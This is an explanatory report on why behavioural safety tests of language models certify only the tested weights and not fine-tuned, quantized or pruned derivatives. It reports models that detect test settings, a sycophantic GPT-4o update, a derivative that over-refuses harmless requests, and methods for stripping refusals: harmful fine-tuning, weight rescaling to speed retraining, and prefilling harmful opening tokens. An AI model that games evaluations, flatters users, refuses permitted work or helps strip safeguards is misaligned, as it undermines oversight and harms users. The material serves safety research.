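# Why behavioral evaluation certifies a function but not a modifiable model

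## What a behavioral test shows and what a released model is

Behavioral evaluation tests an AI model by giving it inputs and judging its outputs, without changing the model. Most safety testing of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works this way. A tester sends the model a set of harmful requests, a grader (often another model) judges the replies, and the score is the share judged acceptable. But people change models after testing them. Developers train them further, customers adapt them to their own work, and hobbyists compress them to run on cheaper machines. Each change produces an untested model, and it is not obvious how much of the old score still applies to it.

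In August 2025, OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports their results on a standard test of forbidden requests, in categories such as hate, self-harm and illegal advice. The larger model scored between 0.967 and 1.000 in every category. A score of 1.000, the maximum, means that the grader found no unsafe replies.

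Suppose a hospital downloads gpt-oss-120b and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on medical notes. A hobbyist quantizes the same model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. There are now three models, but the test covered only the one OpenAI published. OpenAI states in the model card that its results describe "default performance" unless noted otherwise. The hospital's copy may well refuse as reliably as the original, but someone would have to test it to find out.

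### Weights, function and modification

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion of them, in a file of about 65 gigabytes. When a user types a request, the program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the calculation and gets a probability for every token that might come next. The network's function is this mapping from inputs to outputs, written f(x; w), where x is the input and w is all the weights. In a behavioral test, the tester keeps w fixed and observes f(x; w) for a chosen set of inputs.

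Training sets the network's weights. The training program has the network predict the next token of some text, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, makes those changes, and repeats the process a very large number of times. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, so a hospital can afford it.

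Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, much like rounding 0.731 to 0.75. OpenAI had already quantized most of the gpt-oss weights to 4.25 bits each and ran the later stages of training with the rounding in place, so its scores are for a quantized model. Any further rounding by the hobbyist is a new change. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, usually by setting them to zero. All of these count as modifications because they change the weights after the evaluation, whether or not anyone meant to affect safety.

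An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes open-weight models from "open source" ones because most developers who publish weights don't publish the training code and data. A modified copy of a released model is called a derivative.

### Capability, refusal and safeguards

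gpt-oss-120b scored 1.000 on requests for help with violent crime. The score measures whether the model refuses such requests, not whether it is capable of helping with them. A model that knew nothing useful about violent crime could get the same score as one that knew a great deal and had learned to decline. This difference hardly matters to a user of the unmodified model, but it matters a lot once somebody removes the refusals.

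In August 2026 the University of Waterloo reported that its researchers, working with the security research group FAR.AI, had tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. How dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards depends on its capabilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. It cites evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss card that a malicious party could also use fine-tuning to improve a model's harmful capabilities, so a low score on a capability test can become outdated too.

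Trained refusal is a safeguard inside the weights, while other safeguards, such as filters on requests and replies, account monitoring and customer identity checks, are outside them. When OpenAI serves a model from its own computers, users encounter all of these safeguards, but users who download a model get only the weights. This is why OpenAI called its document a model card rather than a system card, and why it told businesses that they would need to add their own protections. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off.

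### Two limits of testing

The gpt-oss scores already illustrate one limit of behavioral testing. On the standard test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.000 for requests about non-violent crime. On OpenAI's harder test, which used long conversations closer to what real users write, the same weights scored 0.692 in the corresponding category. The harder prompts tested parts of the function that the standard ones had missed.

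No feasible number of prompts closes this gap. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so there are about 10⁵³ possible ten-token prompts, and the models accept far longer ones. A tester who draws prompts at random from some population can estimate the failure rate for that population quite well, but an attacker searches for the prompts that cause failures. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, in which case even a large sample may misrepresent ordinary behavior. The usual remedies are more prompts, harder prompts, and people who deliberately attack the model, all of which take a lot of work.

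Suppose a tester had the complete table of f(x; w) for every possible x. The tester would know everything about how the model behaves with its present weights, but not how it will behave after the hospital fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning computes its changes from the weights, and quantization rounds the weights themselves. Many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same function, so the tester cannot work back from the table to the weights. The same modification, applied to two of these settings, can produce models that behave differently. This can happen even in a network with only two weights.

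Something close to this is possible in real language models too. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built altered versions of three small models that refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals. Under harmful fine-tuning, the altered versions reached a high rate of compliance by the fifth step, while the originals needed 10 to 25. Their behavior did not match perfectly, since some altered models did better or worse than their originals against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal). The researchers also made these models on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. The experiment does show that a tester could give two models the same verdict on refusal even though one is much easier to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests.

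Both limits end with a model doing something its test score did not predict, but they call for different work. A better set of prompts helps only with the sampling problem. The modification problem requires someone to change the weights and test the result, or to find an argument from the weights themselves.

### Who changes a model after the test

The developer is usually the first to modify a released model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers. Casper and colleagues report that outside evaluators then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The fault was found only after release, even though OpenAI could see, test and withdraw the modified model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a system after any material change to the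 training data, the training methods, the architecture, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

The tested model can differ slightly from the shipped one even without an update. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports tests on a "near-final checkpoint" of gpt-oss, a version saved late in training with capabilities similar to the final model's. Developers also build new models from old ones. OpenAI later built gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for safety reasoning, from gpt-oss. It could test these before release, but they are also open-weight, so it cannot recall them.

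Customers can also modify some closed models, because some companies let them fine-tune a model through an online service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a separate level of access and gives GPT-5 as its example. The weights stay on the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect the training data that a customer sends, test the resulting derivative and shut it off. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that a provider can detect and revoke misuse of this kind, though the provider has to look for it first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, emphasizes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. It is right that any model customers can fine-tune has this weakness, but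 it leaves out that the provider can then do a lot about a hosted derivative and almost nothing about a downloaded one.

People who download open weights also modify them. Most presumably mean no harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Others do mean harm, or at least want the refusals gone, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The skill required is less of a barrier than it seems. Tse and colleagues sort users into four levels, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organizations with resources like a developer's own, and observe that users at different levels help one another. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

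The original developer sees almost none of this. It can download and test the derivatives that people post publicly, but it can't see copies on private machines. Toh and Jain note that a host can monitor a model's use after release, limit it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off access or discontinue the model, and that publishing the model forfeits all of these options for every downloaded copy. They conclude that the evaluation of a released model "does not transfer" to its derivatives. This seems correct if it means that a good score for the original is not by itself evidence of a good score for a derivative. It is a little strong if it means that derivatives are always worse, since plenty of them may behave exactly as the original did.

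Open and closed models differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take an open model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse. But existing copies survive, and anyone who kept one can upload it again. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face. Releasing a corrected version does not solve the problem either, because nobody has to install it. Tse and colleagues describe open release as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. If a test missed a flaw in GPT-4o, OpenAI could limit the damage by reverting to an older version, but it could not do the same for gpt-oss, so any flaw in that model needed to be found before its release in August 2025.

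### The thesis and its strongest rival

This suggests that a behavioral evaluation can certify, at best, the function a model computes with its current weights. A safety claim about a model that people will modify must also cover the modified versions, so it must state which kinds of modification it covers and up to what budget of compute, data or money.

Few now dispute that evaluations of open-weight models should account for modified versions. OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss card that testing should include a reasonable range of the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes malicious fine-tuning part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues ask developers to reason about a distribution of downstream variants, and treat ordinary input-output tests as only a lower bound on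 how badly a model could behave.

The serious disagreement is about models whose weights never leave their developer's computers. A provider that serves one fixed set of weights, with filters and monitoring around it, can test that system exactly as customers will use it. If no one is going to fine-tune the weights, it seems odd to hold their response to fine-tuning against the system. Tse and colleagues accept a version of this argument when they write that developers can assess proprietary models as deployed, with refusal training and monitoring in place. On this view, sampling is the only real problem in testing a closed model, and effort spent on modified copies would be better spent on improving the test prompts.

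This argument is strong if the weights really do stay fixed, and Jiang and colleagues do not quite answer it. They hold that behavioral evaluation is insufficient even with fixed weights because an adversary can change open weights, but the provider in the argument has not published its weights. The weak point is more likely the assumption that the weights stay fixed, which requires that the developer not retrain the model for as long as the safety claim is supposed to hold, that it sell no fine-tuning service for the model, and that nobody steal the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025, but research suggests that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

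## Two networks with the same outputs that respond differently to change

The smallest network that shows the modification problem multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, so f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. Suppose network A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, while network B has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both compute f(x) = x, so no behavioral test can distinguish them.

We now train each network for one step on the input x = 1 with a target y of 0, which pushes the output down from 1 toward 0. The loss, ½(f − y)², measures how wrong the output is. The training method, gradient descent, computes how strongly the loss depends on each weight (the gradient) and subtracts that amount times the learning rate, here 0.01, from the weight. The gradient is (f − y)·w₂·x for w₁ and (f − y)·w₁·x for w₂.

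In Network A both gradients are 1, so both weights fall to 0.99 and the output falls to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. In Network B the gradient is 0.1 for w₁ and 10 for w₂, so w₁ falls only from 10 to 9.999, while w₂ falls from 0.1 to 0. The output is now 0, so Network B has reached the target in one step. Network A would take about 50 steps to get halfway.

Rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25 also affects the two networks differently. Network A doesn't change, because its weights are already multiples of 0.25. In Network B, the 10 stays the same but the 0.1 becomes 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

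Both problems arise because Network B multiplies any change in its small weight by 10. Neyshabur's *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes the same pattern in larger networks with unbalanced weights, where gradient descent can make the small weights much larger while barely changing the large ones. In one of its examples, two networks start with the same function and compute very different ones after a single update.

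### The tangent kernel

The general reason takes a few lines to derive. Write ∇f(x) for the list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how much f(x) changes per small change in that weight. One training step on an example (x, y) with learning rate η changes the weights by −η·(f(x) − y)·∇f(x). If the change is small, the output for any input x′ then moves by the inner product of ∇f(x′) with that change (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). So

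change in f(x′) ≈ −η · (f(x) − y) · K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x).

K is the tangent kernel. In the two-weight network with x = x′ = 1, the list ∇f is (w₂, w₁), so K = w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for Network A and 100.01 for Network B. The formula predicts that the output will fall by 0.02 in Network A and by 1.0001 in Network B. It actually fell by 0.0199 and 1. The discrepancy is the second-order term that the approximation drops.

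A behavioral test can establish that w₁·w₂ = 1, and therefore how large the error f(x) − y will be for any training example, but it can't establish the value of w₁² + w₂². When the product is 1, this sum is at least 2. Network A's sum is exactly 2, so it is as slow to retrain as any network of this kind can be. The sum has no upper limit. For example, weights of 1,000 and 0.001 also compute f(x) = x, and their kernel is about a million.

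The formula also applies when a model is trained on one input and tested on another. If x is one of the hospital's medical notes and x′ is a harmful request, K(x′, x) governs how much the first training step on the note changes the model's answer to the request.

A language model has an output for each possible next token, so its kernel is a table of numbers instead of a single number. Ren and Sutherland worked out this version, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to models that refuse too much. One training step on x changes the next-token log-probabilities for x′ by the learning rate times three factors. The first depends only on the model's current probabilities for x′, and the second only on the gap between its prediction for x and the training target. A tester who knew the whole function would know both, but would need the weights to find the third factor, the kernel.

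The formula describes one small step of fine-tuning, and it remains useful over a run of many steps only if the kernel stays roughly constant. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaves this way when the task is framed as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly changes direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction). So the kernel seems a decent guide to fine-tuning, though neither result guarantees this for a long or unusual run.

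### How much of this carries over to real models

Like Networks A and B, two language models can have different weights but produce the same outputs. A language model's attention heads compute scores for how much each token should draw on the others, using two tables of weights called the query and key projections. The scores depend only on the product of the two tables, so multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves every output of the model unchanged.

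In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) took an ELECTRA model trained to classify sentences as positive or negative and wrote it in two forms that made identical predictions. Kim pruned both with the same rule, which ranks attention heads by the size of their gradients and removes 22 of them. The rule chose four different heads in the two forms. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. This was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons, so it doesn't show the typical effect. The gap came entirely from the choice of heads, since removing the same 22 heads from both forms would have left two models that still agreed.

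The two-weight example exaggerates in some ways. Real quantizers split the weights into blocks and give each block its own scale instead of rounding all weights to one fixed grid, so 0.1 would survive rounding if it did not share a block with a 10. Engineers also use the rescaling freedom to make rounding less harmful. Kim notes that compression software routinely evens out the ranges of neighboring layers before rounding, which leaves the function unchanged.

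Most developers also train with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust each weight's step to the typical size of its gradient. *Transforming Rank* (2026) shows that if a network's weight tables are made λ times larger without changing its function, keeping training on the same course requires a learning rate λ² times larger with plain gradient descent, but only λ times larger with Adam. In the two-weight example, Adam's first step moves every weight by about 0.01, whatever its gradient. Network A goes to 0.9801 as before, and Network B goes to 9.99 × 0.09 = 0.8991. Network B still changes more than Network A, but by about 5 times as much instead of about 50.

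The difference between the two networks also depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 1, Network A also reaches 0 in a single step, and at 0.03, Network B overshoots to about −2. With only one training example, the choice of rate can cancel out the whole difference. This is harder in a large network, because the outputs respond strongly to some combinations of weights and weakly to others, and one learning rate has to suit them all. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that uses this. It inflates parts of the weights and compensates elsewhere, so that the function stays the same but stable training requires steps too small to achieve much. A lopsided network can therefore be harder to fine-tune as well as easier.

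Models that nobody has tampered with are not very lopsided, at least in the respect that Kim measured. Across eight public models, balancing the paired tables took scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. A factor of 0.837 in the two-weight network would raise the kernel from 2 to about 2.13, far below 100. But rescaling is only one way for networks to differ internally. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers from identical weights on two tasks in opposite orders, then gave both the same further training. Of 20 pairs, 16 came to match closely in accuracy, yet their internal activity still differed measurably. This is weak evidence here, because the matched networks disagreed on about 3% of images and so did not compute the same function.

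### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Braun, Grant and Saxe prove a more general result in *Not all solutions are created equal* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025). They study networks of the form ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are now matrices (tables of weights) and W₁x is the network's hidden representation of the input. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse changes the hidden representation but not the output. In one example, they chose weights so that the hidden representations, plotted as points, formed an elephant, and the network still did its task as well as any network of its kind could.

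They then calculated how much error two kinds of random noise would cause. Noise of variance σ² in the inputs adds (σ²/2)·‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected error, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This expression depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the function the network computes. Selecting the networks most robust to input noise would therefore reveal almost nothing about their hidden representations.

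With noise in the weights, the expected error depends on each layer separately, through the sum ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds the training inputs. The networks that minimize this sum all have essentially the same hidden representation, up to rotations and reflections, which the training data determine. So robustness to noise in the weights does constrain the inside of the network.

For the two-weight network with x = 1, the sum is w₁² + w₂², which is also the tangent kernel. More generally, adding a little random noise of variance σ² to any network's weights gives the output a variance of about σ²·K(x, x). Input noise affects Networks A and B identically, but small weight noise of equal variance produces about 50 times as much output variance in Network B as in Network A.

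Networks with nonlinear steps are too complicated for a full proof of this kind, so Braun and colleagues ran simulations. They trained networks of 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, starting from eight random settings. The units were ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Scaling up a ReLU's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor does not change the network's function. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) points out that networks related in this way generally follow different paths when trained.

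The researchers rewrote each trained network in four ways. They rescaled its units, added units with no outgoing connection, duplicated units while halving their outgoing weights, or altered the first layer in directions absent from the training images. Without noise, none of the rewritten networks did worse on test images. With noise in the weights, the first three kinds lost accuracy faster than the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. With noise in the inputs, only the fourth kind did worse than the originals.

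The fourth kind matches the original on ordinary images but not on inputs that point in the unused directions, such as random noise. A tester who used a wider range of inputs would detect the difference. The other three kinds match the originals on every possible input, so a tester would have to disturb the weights to find any difference.

Random noise is a fairly mild modification. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, and a network that tolerates random noise may still be disrupted by a targeted change. Braun and colleagues also made the fragile networks deliberately from more robust trained ones. They suggest that training methods that favor small weights may lead to robust networks, which would be reassuring about ordinary models if this holds at scale.

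### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student then preferred cats too. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model. The original model named the cat as its favorite animal in 3.1% of answers. A student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher did so in 2.9%, and one trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats did so in 91.1%.

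In the original paper, Cloud and colleagues tied the effect to the student's starting weights. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) summarize that paper's theorem in *Learning Through Noise*: if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the data contains. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

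A small experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the role of the starting weights. Li and colleagues trained a teacher network to classify digits, leaving some spare outputs untrained. They then trained a student network only to copy those spare outputs on images of random noise, never on digits. The student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly when it had the same starting weights as the teacher. With different starting weights, it classified 9.52% correctly, about the level of guessing among ten digits.

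Li and colleagues explain the result with the tangent kernel. When the teacher learned the digits, its spare outputs on noise also shifted, by an amount that depends on the kernel between digits and noise. When the student copies those spare outputs, its outputs on digits shift in turn, by an amount that depends on its own kernel between noise and digits. If both networks have the same weights, their kernels match, and the two effects combine into a matrix times its own transpose, which never reverses a direction. The student therefore moves toward the correct digits or stays put. If the weights differ, the kernels differ too, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only a single step of training. Over longer runs, Li and colleagues found that the student's movement toward the correct answers was weak and noisy but persistent.

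Later work has shown that shared weights are less essential than this suggests. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random hidden layers and still saw transfer, as long as the output layers matched and there were enough spare outputs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. The table gives some of the results for students trained on number lists. The middle column is the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student, and the last column is the typical increase among those students.

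| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

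In Pythia, a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary for it. But in OLMo, models that shared training data but not initial weights transferred slightly more than models that shared only initial weights. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

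Other results still conflict. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights, and report that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, found the effect under full fine-tuning too, with suitable training settings, and so did Tang and colleagues.

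Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives an account that could reconcile some of this, in which the starting weights matter for some traits and hardly at all for others. In the digit experiment, the trait travels through the hidden layers, which depend on the starting weights. A language model's preference for a single word can instead travel through its output layer, where separately trained models tend to arrive at similar relations between words. Madl also found that a language model's tendency to agree with the user travels mostly through its hidden layers.

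These experiments are suggestive about what a behavioral test can certify, but none is a clean test. They show that a dataset's content alone isn't enough to predict how it will change a model. However, students with different starting weights generally also compute different functions. OLMo and Qwen answer many questions differently, and two networks with different random hidden layers also give different outputs. So when training on the same numbers changes one student but not another, the cause could be the difference in weights or the difference in behavior. A clean test would copy a student, change the copy's weights without changing its outputs (for example, by rescaling its attention heads), and train both on the same numbers. Kim's pruning experiment has this design, but for a different kind of modification.

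### The claim that needs testing

A few symbols make the safety claim for a modifiable model exact. Write m(w) for the weights that a modification m produces from the original weights w. Let M be the set of modifications under consideration, B the budget, H a measure of the harm that a model does, and τ the highest acceptable level. The claim is then:

for every m in M with cost(m) ≤ B, H(m(w)) < τ.

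A behavioral evaluation estimates H(w), which is the case where the modification does nothing and costs nothing.

The two-weight networks show how much the claim depends on M and B (the budget B is unrelated to Network B). Suppose that the output for x = 1 represents a model's tendency to refuse, and that harm becomes unacceptable once it falls to 0.5. Let M contain only training steps toward 0 at a learning rate of 0.01, and measure the budget in steps. With a budget of one step, the claim is true of Network A and false of Network B. With a budget of 100 steps, it is false of both, since Network A's output falls to about 0.33. If M allows any learning rate, the claim is false of Network A even with a budget of one step. Calling Network A "safe against fine-tuning" makes no sense until someone specifies M and B.

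M should also include combinations of changes, at least if the claim is about attackers. Anyone who has Network A can turn it into Network B by multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing the other by 10, which takes almost no computation, and then fine-tune the result. The hospital would have no reason to do this, but someone who wanted to remove the refusals might. Combined changes can also defeat defenses. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of methods for slowing down fine-tuning, including their own, though this requires a proportional increase in the model's size. Their defense may therefore support a claim about accidental misuse but not one about determined attackers.

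The budget is necessary because unlimited retraining can turn any model into any other model of the same architecture. In the extreme case, a person replaces every weight with the weights of a harmful model. Without a budget, the claim would hold only if no setting of the weights were harmful. That depends only on the architecture, so the claim would be equally true or false of a network with random weights. Rosati and colleagues therefore exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch. For gpt-oss-120b, a budget near the cost of its original training would make the claim pointless, because someone with those resources would not need OpenAI's weights.

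One successful modification within the budget refutes the claim, but even a hundred failed attempts don't prove it. Algebra can show whether the claim is true for the two-weight network. No one has a comparable proof for a language model with billions of weights, so the evidence there has to come from experiments.

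## Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Chat models often refuse fewer harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, even when nobody intends to change how safe they are. This can happen when a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical notes that contain no harmful requests and no refusals.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass through the data on Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

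Training on Alpaca raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly raised the rates slightly less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. Training on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of questions about images, raised Llama's rate from 0% to 18.8%. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect, with Llama reaching 80.0% after training on 100 harmful examples.

Both models' safety weakened most consistently on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues also found that larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety more. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. Adding 250 examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

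### Testing a fine-tuned model more than once

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) set out to study this problem on newer models but found a more basic one, that their measurements kept changing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, after removing any safety-related questions. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model after each pass. They repeated each run with five random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples). With the extra runs described below, this gave 150 fine-tuned copies. They tested the copies on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and scored each copy by the share of requests it fulfilled.

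The score rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, and further passes either raised it more or left it unchanged. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four passes scored 0.73 or 0.82, depending only on the seed.

The size of the rise is hard to interpret because the paper describes both original models as instruction-tuned, but its download links use the names of the versions without instruction training. If the researchers used those versions, the originals had little refusal training to lose, and part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions. This problem doesn't apply to the spread between seeds.

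Testing also adds randomness. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, while at higher temperatures it picks partly by chance. Fraser and colleagues tested the same copies five times at a temperature of 0.7 and got different scores each time, with a wider spread for fine-tuned copies than for the originals. When asked to write an attack on Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user on one try and complied on another.

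If the hospital retests only once, but on the exact copy it will use, other seeds are irrelevant. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, the sampling of replies and the judge. If the copy fulfills 10% of 440 requests, the usual margin of error for the choice of prompts alone gives a range of about 7% to 13%. More prompts and repeated tests will reduce this uncertainty.

A developer who fine-tunes one copy to predict how customers' copies will behave has a harder problem. The safety claim covers every modification m, and each seed counts as a separate m. Even with one dataset and one set of training options, if the developer tests five copies with five seeds, a sixth copy has a one in six chance of scoring worse than all five, because each of the six is equally likely to be the worst.

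Fraser and colleagues used extra runs to test whether any training at all would do this damage. They had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The harmfulness scores were much lower than after training on the human-written answers, and the first pass on the Dolly questions even made the model safer. So the damage seems to come mostly from the new content or format of the data, and the hospital can't assume that training on its notes will have the same effect as training on Alpaca.

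The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service, and the copies were safer on average than the original. According to OpenAI's logs, the company tested each copy against its usage policies before switching it on, and the researchers suspect it added other safeguards too. But one copy refused most hateful requests and answered others with threats and insults, a change from the original that a refusal rate alone would not reveal.

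### Fine-tuned models that people have published

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the fine-tuning. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested models that others had already fine-tuned and posted on Hugging Face, seven derived from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four from Qwen3-1.7B. They compared each model with its original on 15 public benchmarks.

On the safety benchmarks, the Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points, while the Qwen group gained 0.7. The Llama average includes the model from before instruction training, which isn't a derivative and did worst of all. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The averages also include a Llama model whose refusals were deliberately removed and a Qwen model trained on harmful data, so they don't measure benign fine-tuning alone. Oddly, the Llama model without refusals lost only 1.9 points, which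 makes comparisons between such small models on these benchmarks a little doubtful.

The variation within each group is more informative than the averages. The Llama derivatives ranged from 14.2 points worse than the original to 6.2 points better, and the Qwen derivatives from 13.5 points worse to 18.5 points better. The Qwen model that improved most had been adapted for calling software functions. It also refused far more harmless requests, losing 29.7 points on the over-refusal benchmarks, so it may have become safer mainly by refusing more requests of all kinds.

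Han and Takahashi picked well-documented models, so their sample isn't representative of Hugging Face. Still, their results fit the milder reading of Toh and Jain's conclusion, because the original model's score predicted its derivatives' scores poorly, but the derivatives didn't always score worse.

A fall in refusals also doesn't mean a model has learned anything dangerous. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing safety damage from fine-tuning, makes this point about its own fine-tuned models, which were not deliberately trained on harmful data.

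### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. This is the best-known explanation of why fine-tuning on summaries or recipes would weaken a model's refusal to explain burglary.

Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer, with first token h₁. A language model writes one token at a time, so

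P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. The second can stay close to 1, in which case the model will still complete a harmful answer once it has started one.

Several observations suggest that real models need to learn little more than an opening phrase to look safe on a test. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing the base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered that rate to 2.1%.

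Conversely, when the chat model's reply was made to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases. Along a harmful answer, the chat model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's mainly over the first few tokens.

Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes a model for replies it wrote itself, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it never gets penalized for one.

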